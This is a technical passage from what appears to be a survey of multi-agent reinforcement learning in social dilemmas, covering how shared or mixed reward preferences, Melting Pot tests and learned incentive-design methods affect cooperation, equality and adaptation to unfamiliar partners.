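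In HarvestPatch, the score of 0.76 means that the poorer half earned 48% less than the average. Their earnings were well below the average for identical altruists, but most identical altruists also earned far less than that average. An altruist in a mixed population may therefore earn less than its neighbours but more than a typical altruist in a population of identical altruists.

### One shared preference, very different rewards

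Later experiments show that the choice of shared preference can greatly affect equality, even without a mixture. Mohamed and colleagues measured equality with Nash welfare, which they calculated by adding 1 to each agent's return, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1. Five agents with returns of 300 have a Nash welfare of 300. If four have returns of 375 and one has 0, the total is the same but Nash welfare falls to 114.

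The table covers four kinds of five-agent group in their version of Clean Up. If all five agents cleaned equally, the two poorest would do 40% of the cleaning.

| Shared preference | Others' rewards | Collective return | Poorest agent's return | Nash welfare | Cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | Not used | 248 | 5 | 37 | – |
| Benevolence | True | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 96% |
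| Benevolence | Estimated | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 89% |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 51% |

The benevolent group with true rewards produced the most, but its poorest agent cleaned and got no apples. The inequity-averse group's total was about 12% lower, but its poorest agent earned almost as much as the average. With seven agents, the most productive benevolent group collected 2,609 apples, and two of its members got none.

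In Commons Harvest, the poorest agent did worse in the group that collected more apples. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 apples in total, but one agent took about 560 and the poorest got less than one. Selfish agents collected 211 in total, and the poorest of them got 28.

Escape Room has the same problem, because the agents that pull the lever lose reward so that the others can leave. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent that was ahead. The agents then shared the job of pulling the lever. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13, because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

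### Filling every place with the same policy

A group can also have a high collective return only because its members know what to expect from one another. Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot in 2021 to detect this. It tests trained agents without letting them learn any further, in three kinds of group:

- **Resident.** Most of the players come from the trained group, and a few are strangers.
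- **Visitor.** Most of the players are strangers.
- **Universalization.** The test picks one trained policy at random and uses copies of it for every player. It asks, in effect, what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

In the earlier example with five agents and one river, two permanent cleaners and three permanent pickers harvest 80 apples. Five copies of any one of these agents would harvest nothing, because either no one would pick or no one would clean, so the group's universalization score is zero. Five agents that each clean with probability 0.4 harvest only about 52 apples on average, but five copies of any one of them would do just as well.

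Copies of one policy can still divide the work if the policy responds to what other players do. For example, an agent that cleans only when fewer than two others are cleaning could pass the test, as long as the copies don't all react at the same moment. The test therefore penalises fixed roles rather than division of labour itself.

In the game with two chemical cycles, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained with OPRE did well in training and in the other tests but scored poorly on universalization. Some had learned specialised policies that relied on other agents behaving in a particular way.

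Fixed roles can also lower a group's return in the resident and visitor tests, because Melting Pot draws each player independently. If a population consists of permanent cleaners and pickers, as in the earlier example, a group drawn at random often has the wrong number of cleaners. Leibo and colleagues penalise fixed specialisation on purpose, because they want agents to take up roles in response to the players they meet.

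Language-model agents can depend on one another in a similar way. In the river-cleaning game of OpenSocialJax, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Guo and colleagues found that no agent learned every combination, because each learned only from its own attempts. A team can still clean the river if its members know different combinations, but five copies of one agent would all be missing the same combinations.

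Agents that share rewards can also fail with unfamiliar partners because they have met only cooperators in training, which lets defectors exploit them. For example, in Melting Pot's versions of Stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two of the three algorithms did about as well in training with shared rewards as with individual ones, but with unfamiliar partners the agents with shared rewards scored closer to random play.

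### Madhushani and colleagues' mixed groups

Training in a group with mixed targets might prepare agents better for unfamiliar partners, because it exposes them to more kinds of behaviour. Madhushani and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training agents with different SVO targets, freezing their policies, and then training a new agent to maximise its own reward against them.

Three of their games are based on simple payoff tables. Two players walk around a map collecting green items, which stand for cooperating, and red items, which stand for defecting. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive a payoff that depends on what they are carrying. A player with three green items and one red counts as cooperating with probability 0.75.

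The table shows what a player can expect from one interaction if its partner cooperates with probability p.

| Game | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperating pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4p | 2 | p is above 0.5 |
| Chicken | 2 + p | 5p | p is below 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3p | 1 + 4p | Never |

In Stag Hunt, a player should do what its partner does, and in Chicken it should do the opposite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always gives a higher reward within a single interaction.

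For each of these games, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. In Externality mushrooms, which has five players, they added a fifth agent at 90°. Each agent learned from the weighted-sum version of SVO and played half its episodes with copies of itself and half with the other agents. For comparison, they trained equally large groups of selfish agents in the same way. They ran everything three times.

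The mixed targets produced varied policies in all four games. In the three payoff games, agents with higher targets carried a larger share of green items, while the selfish agents all carried similar mixes. In Externality mushrooms, agents with high targets ate more green and blue mushrooms, which reward other players, while agents with low targets ate red and sometimes orange ones. Eating an orange mushroom reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and can destroy red mushrooms that others might have eaten.

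### Scores with unfamiliar partners

The new selfish agents then played with unfamiliar partners from Melting Pot 2.0. The payoff games had ten kinds of test and Externality mushrooms had four. In the payoff games, some partners always cooperated, some always defected and others responded to what the agent did.

The table gives the average scores, on a scale where the best agent in each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Bold marks the highest score for each game, excluding the exploiters trained directly on the tests. Some agents also trained against earlier, less skilled versions of their partners.

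| Agent | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Externality mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against SVO agents | **0.876** | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Trained against SVO agents and their earlier versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Trained against selfish agents | 0.856 | **0.745** | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Trained against selfish agents and their earlier versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | **0.783** | **0.846** |
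| Original selfish agents | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |
| Exploiters | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Training against SVO agents was not clearly better than training against selfish ones in any game. It scored slightly higher in Stag hunt (0.876 against 0.856), and the difference in Externality mushrooms was negligible. When earlier versions were included, training against selfish partners scored higher in all four games. Random play scored 0 in every game, which may make all the trained agents look better than they were.

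The 0.02 lead in Stag hunt could easily be chance. In Prisoner's dilemma, all the newly trained agents learned to defect whatever their partner did, yet their scores differed by as much as 0.08, ranging from 0.702 to 0.783. Madhushani and colleagues had no explanation for this.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence that mixed partners had an effect. In Stag hunt, the selfish partners always defected, so an agent trained against them learned to defect with everyone. An agent trained against SVO partners met both cooperators and defectors, and learned to cooperate mostly with the cooperators. It also sometimes cooperated with partners that always defected, which earns 0 instead of 2 and may have reduced its advantage.

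In Chicken, training against SVO agents also taught the new agent to respond to its partner, but it scored lower than agents trained against selfish partners. Some test partners cooperated about 40% of the time. Cooperating with them earns 2.4, while defecting earns 2, and the SVO-trained agent cooperated less often than the others. Learning to adapt doesn't help much if the agent adapts wrongly to the partners in the test.

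### Why the Prisoner's dilemma was different

The SVO agents in the Prisoner's dilemma differed in how much they cooperated, but none made its cooperation depend on what its partner did. Defecting is the best reply both to a partner that always cooperates and to one that always defects, so a selfish agent trained against any mixture of the two learns to defect every time.

Many of the test partners did respond to the agent's behaviour. One played tit-for-tat, and others stopped cooperating for good after one or two defections. Over ten interactions with a tit-for-tat partner that starts by cooperating, an agent earns 30 if it always cooperates and 14 if it always defects (5 the first time and 1 each time after that). The agent could have learned this only by meeting partners that reciprocate, and varying the SVO angle didn't produce any.

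This study measures how varied the policies were and how well a newcomer adapted to unfamiliar partners, but not the collective return of the mixed groups. In the payoff games, the test scores count only the newcomer's return, so a newcomer can raise its score while lowering the group's total. For example, when it defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earns more but the pair earns 5 instead of 6.

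### Partners that leave something to do

The benefit of varied partners differs between games even when agents have no SVO targets. McKee, Leibo and colleagues found that agents from larger, more varied populations did better in Overcooked and in Capture the Flag, a team game. In Capture the Flag, the ratings of agents from populations of 16 imply that they would beat agents from populations of one in about 91% of matches. Nearly half of the gain in rating came from adding a second agent to the population. In a traffic game, as in HarvestPatch, population size made no significant difference to reward.

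*PopGen* (2026) gives a more specific reason why training with a population may prepare an agent poorly for new partners. In its version of Overcooked, two common training methods produced populations whose members mostly fetched onions. An agent trained with those partners rarely had to fetch onions itself, and it didn't do so when it met new partners who needed it to. Similarly, an agent in Cleanup could fail to learn to clean if it always trained alongside enough cleaners.

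A greater variety of training partners may not be enough, because a single agent can learn one compromise policy for all of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this tendency and two ways to counter it. Some methods give the agent a summary of how its current partner has behaved. Others store a library of strategies, find the one that best explains the partner's recent actions, and choose a matching response.

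## How the mix of targets is chosen

The designer of a mixed group has to decide which agent gets which target. McKee and colleagues chose their mixes by hand in 2020, but the number of possible mixes grows very quickly with the size of the group. Other researchers have let an algorithm adjust each agent's target during training. Some of these searches ended with different targets and others with nearly identical ones, although all of them allowed the targets to differ.

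### Trying out mixes by hand

The simplest search gives every agent the same target and varies one number. Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange in SocialJax by varying only the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. Testing each value still takes at least one full training run.

Mixed groups have far more settings to try than homogeneous ones. If a designer allows seven target angles, from 0° to 90° in steps of 15°, there are only seven homogeneous groups, whatever the group's size. If the agents are otherwise interchangeable, five of them can have 462 combinations of targets, ten can have 8,008 and thirty can have about 1.9 million. If they also differ in ability or starting position, it matters which agent gets which target, and even five agents can have 16,807 assignments.

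The same thing happens with credo, the weights an agent puts on its own reward, its team's and the whole group's. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) explains that there are 21 ways to set these weights in steps of 0.2, and that an earlier study tried all of them, giving every agent the same weights. If each of the six agents could have its own weights, there would be about 86 million combinations.

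McKee and colleagues kept their search small by varying only the mean and standard deviation of the targets. This works for a group of any size, but it can miss differences that matter. For example, two agents at 75° and three at 25° have a mean of 45° and a standard deviation of 24.5°, and so do two agents at 15° and three at 65°. In the earlier example with five agents and one river, both groups would settle on two cleaners. In the first group, the cleaners must be the two agents at 75°, but in the second they could be any two of the three at 65°.

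A central search also has to restart whenever the agents' incentives change. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, give this as one reason to let agents adjust their own incentives. They add that a central coordinator would have to account for a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that the whole system would fail if the coordinator failed.

### Rewards tuned for each member of a team

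Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, asked whether two teammates do better if each learns its own reward function. The team has one common reward, which measures its success. Each agent plans its actions using a modified version:

guiding reward = team reward + β × novelty

Novelty is close to 0 when the agent is somewhere it visited recently and close to 1 when it hasn't been there for a long time. A positive β therefore encourages an agent to explore, and a negative one encourages it to stay put. Both agents start with β at zero. As they act, a learning algorithm estimates how a small change in β would affect the team's reward and adjusts β to increase that reward.

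Liu and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds. In Food-Shelter, food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and a shelter breaks down with probability 0.3 at each step and stays broken until an agent repairs it. The team does best if one agent gathers food and the other looks after the shelter. In Pursuit, two agents have to trap their prey in a corner, and neither has a special job. The table ranks the average results over 100 runs.

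| What guides the two agents | Food-Shelter | Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| A separate learned reward for each | Best | Second |
| One learned reward for both | Slightly behind | Best |
| The plain team reward | Far behind | Last |

Learning a reward takes computing time that the agents could otherwise use for planning. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each method the same computing time per decision, and the learned rewards still performed better at every time limit they tested.

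Most of the gain in Food-Shelter came from learning a better reward. Letting the two agents' rewards differ added only a little more, even though Liu and colleagues designed the game to require two different jobs. These games are also cooperative, so neither agent had to give anything up for the other.

### Evolving policies and rewards separately

In a social dilemma, a search that scores each agent's target by that agent's own return tends to favour selfish targets. If one agent evolves a reward that makes it clean the river, more apples grow, but its neighbours eat them. Its own return is low, so the search replaces its reward with one from a more successful free-rider.

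Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, avoided this by evolving policies and rewards in separate populations. Each agent's reward for an apple is the usual +1, plus an internal reward from a very small neural network. That network takes in a fading record of all five players' recent rewards and has just 14 adjustable numbers. Training works as follows:

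1. The system draws five policies from a population of 50 and one reward network from a separate population. All five players use that network for the episode.
2. Each policy learns from the game's reward plus the internal reward.
3. Evolution copies policies that earn a high return for themselves.
4. Evolution copies reward networks that produce a high collective return, with small random changes.

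A selfish policy can still spread, but a reward network can't benefit from one player exploiting the others, because its score depends on all five players.

The search requires a lot of training experience. Wang and colleagues ran 500 episodes in parallel and let each agent gather 4 million steps of experience before evolution could act on it. Otherwise, a bad reward network might look good because it happened to be paired with good policies.

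They tested the method in Cleanup and Harvest. With no reward network, the five agents' collective return was about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. Agents get that return in Harvest if they all eat as fast as they can. Giving each agent its own evolved network made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. With a shared network, the agents did about as well as with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

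Five players with the same reward function cooperated well even in Cleanup, which is evidence that a group doesn't always need different rewards. But it doesn't show that sharing a reward function is better than having separate ones, because evolution also selected the separate networks by each agent's own return and the shared networks by the group's return. A fairer test would give each player its own network and select all five by the group's return.

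Separate reward networks did very well when Wang and colleagues protected cooperative agents from free-riders by grouping them with other cooperative agents. In Cleanup, this meant matching agents that had recently done similar amounts of cleaning. The same matching had no effect without reward networks. Matching also requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is, which agents in these games don't normally have.

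The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, a simple network that rewarded an agent when others received reward seemed to be enough. The Harvest networks were more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to react to others' over-harvesting. A new game may therefore require a new search for the target.

### Agents that adjust their own sharing

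In D3C, each agent decides how to divide its reward between itself and the other agents. It learns from the share it keeps plus whatever the others give it. The shares an agent gives and keeps always add up to its full reward, so the method never creates extra reward, unlike the payments in Yang and colleagues' version of Cleanup.

Gemp and colleagues base the search on the price of anarchy, which measures how much a group loses because its members act selfishly. In one of their examples, four drivers each take 65 minutes to get to work. When a new shortcut opens, they all use it out of self-interest, and the journey takes everyone 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. A value of 1 would mean that selfish behaviour does not make the group worse off.

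Calculating this number for a complex game is impractical, so each agent uses a local estimate based on its own progress:

1. The agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward and dividing the rest equally among the others.
2. It changes its shares slightly at random and keeps the new ones for a random number of training steps.
3. If its return falls over that time, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. If not, it leaves them as they were before the trial.

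Each agent has to send the others its rewards but not its policy, so the method takes much less computation than one in which each agent models how all the others learn.

In five-player Cleanup, D3C, which adjusts the agents' targets, raised both collective and individual returns compared with selfish learning. Groups trained to maximise the collective return always split into three agents that ate and two that cleaned. D3C agents took turns and all earned some reward, so adjustable targets don't have to lead to fixed roles.

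Radke and Tilbury's agents adjust their credo weights in a similar way. Each of the six agents has one policy for playing Cleanup and another for changing its weights. Every 96 episodes, the second policy can move 0.2 of the weight from one kind of reward to another or leave the weights unchanged. It learns from the reward the agent received under its current weights. Each agent has about 3,300 chances to change its weights over the experiment.

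All six agents started by learning only from the whole group's reward, a setting known to perform poorly. Groups with adjustable weights ended with an average reward of 320, compared with 264 for groups that kept the starting weights. In the trial that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, three agents cleaned and three picked apples at first, as in the groups with fixed weights. One cleaner later switched to picking, which produced the better split of two cleaners and four pickers.

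Agents that all used the same formula, always learning from the average reward of a two-agent team, did better still. The search therefore found a mixture that beat one homogeneous group but not the best one tested. With only four trials of each kind, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

### Roles based on SVO

*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) introduces RESVO, a method that learns the division of labour during training. Agents learn how much reward to share with one another, and each agent's social value orientation (SVO) emerges from this sharing, so the designer doesn't have to choose an SVO angle for it.

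RESVO then uses the SVOs to give each agent a role embedding, a list of numbers that describes its role. The agent's policy takes this list as an extra input, so two agents with the same view of the river can act differently if their roles differ. Two additional training terms shape the roles:

- **A rank regulariser** limits how many independent patterns the embeddings contain. With a rank of two, for example, each agent's embedding is a blend of two basic patterns, which might correspond to cleaning and picking.
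- **A mutual information term** strengthens the link between roles and behaviour. Without it, agents could have different embeddings but ignore them.

RESVO agents learned to cooperate and divide the work in a stable way in social dilemmas of varying complexity. But the designer sets the number of basic roles by choosing the rank. If agents trained this way end up with different SVOs, that may be partly because the method is biased toward distinct roles.

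### Newer methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change incentives during training, but not all of them give each agent its own target. DRIVE, from *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), uses the same exchange rule for every agent. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that reward. The first agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own reward.

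Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. If the victim's average is also −3, it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the victim with 0, so cooperating is now better whatever the other player does.

The swap works with any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so DRIVE needs no retuning if the rewards are rescaled. The angle penalty is less robust to rescaling, because a penalty of the same weight has less effect when rewards are larger.

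*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also uses the same rule for every agent. Each agent computes one policy change that would raise its own return and another that would raise the group's, then combines them. The balance between the two can vary with an agent's circumstances. In the paper's version of Cleanup, for example, two agents start near the waste and two start further away.

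By contrast, in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a leader offers each agent its own payments and looks for those that steer the agents towards its goal at low cost. The algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, where no small change to the payments would bring an immediate improvement, though a very different set of payments could be better. Each agent also solves a separate decision problem, which leaves out much of what makes Cleanup difficult.

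Language models can also search for rewards, as in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), where they write reward functions for cooperative teams as computer programs. Earlier systems gave the language model only the training results, and it had to infer from them which incentive had caused a failure. The newer method also measures which actions a reward favours and how it credits cooperation. A program could in principle give every agent a different reward, but testing each new version requires training agents on it.

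### Whether free agents choose different targets

A search can show whether agents tend towards different targets only if they can end up with either the same target or different ones. That rules out Wang and colleagues' shared networks, which had to be the same within an episode, and RESVO, which encourages distinct roles. The table shows the results of searches that allowed both outcomes.

| Search | Game | Final targets |
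|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Food-Shelter | Different |
| Liu and colleagues | Pursuit | Nearly the same in most runs |
| Gemp and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma (one run) | The same, with equal weight on both players |
| Gemp and colleagues | Trust-Your-Brother (1,000 runs) | Similar, with overlapping ranges |
| Radke and Tilbury | Six-player Cleanup | Different |

In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two agents around a table, and the one it is after can escape only if the other moves out of the way. Each agent learned to give weight to the other's reward. The agents have the same role in this game, so different target rewards would have no obvious advantage.

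Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the game affects the mix of targets, because they used the same search in two games. In Food-Shelter, one agent usually learned a slightly positive β and went looking for food, while the other learned a slightly negative one and stayed near the shelter. Adding a "stay" action, which is useful only to the agent at the shelter, pushed the two values further apart. In Pursuit, the agents learned nearly the same β, and they would have done better if forced to share one, because learning two values made the search harder without any benefit.

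Even in Food-Shelter, the separate rewards seem to have made up for short-sighted planning. When the agents could plan furthest ahead, those with the plain team reward specialised at least as much as those with separate rewards. The best mix of targets may therefore depend on how well the agents learn and plan, as well as on the game.

Radke and Tilbury's result is harder to interpret. In one pair of teammates, the apple picker put somewhat more weight on its own reward and the cleaner put more on the group's. The targets may have determined the jobs, but the jobs could also have come first, because an agent that already picks apples gains by keeping more of the reward from them. Chance probably also contributed, because the policy that changes the weights picks a random action 20% of the time.

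Retraining the agents with fixed weights would help to separate these explanations. One set of groups would get the final mixture of weights, a second would get the average of those weights for all six agents, and a third would get the same mixture with the weights swapped between agents. If the targets determine the jobs, the agents that receive the cleaners' weights should become cleaners. If the groups with the average weights earned as much as the mixed groups, the search would have found a better average target rather than a useful mixture.
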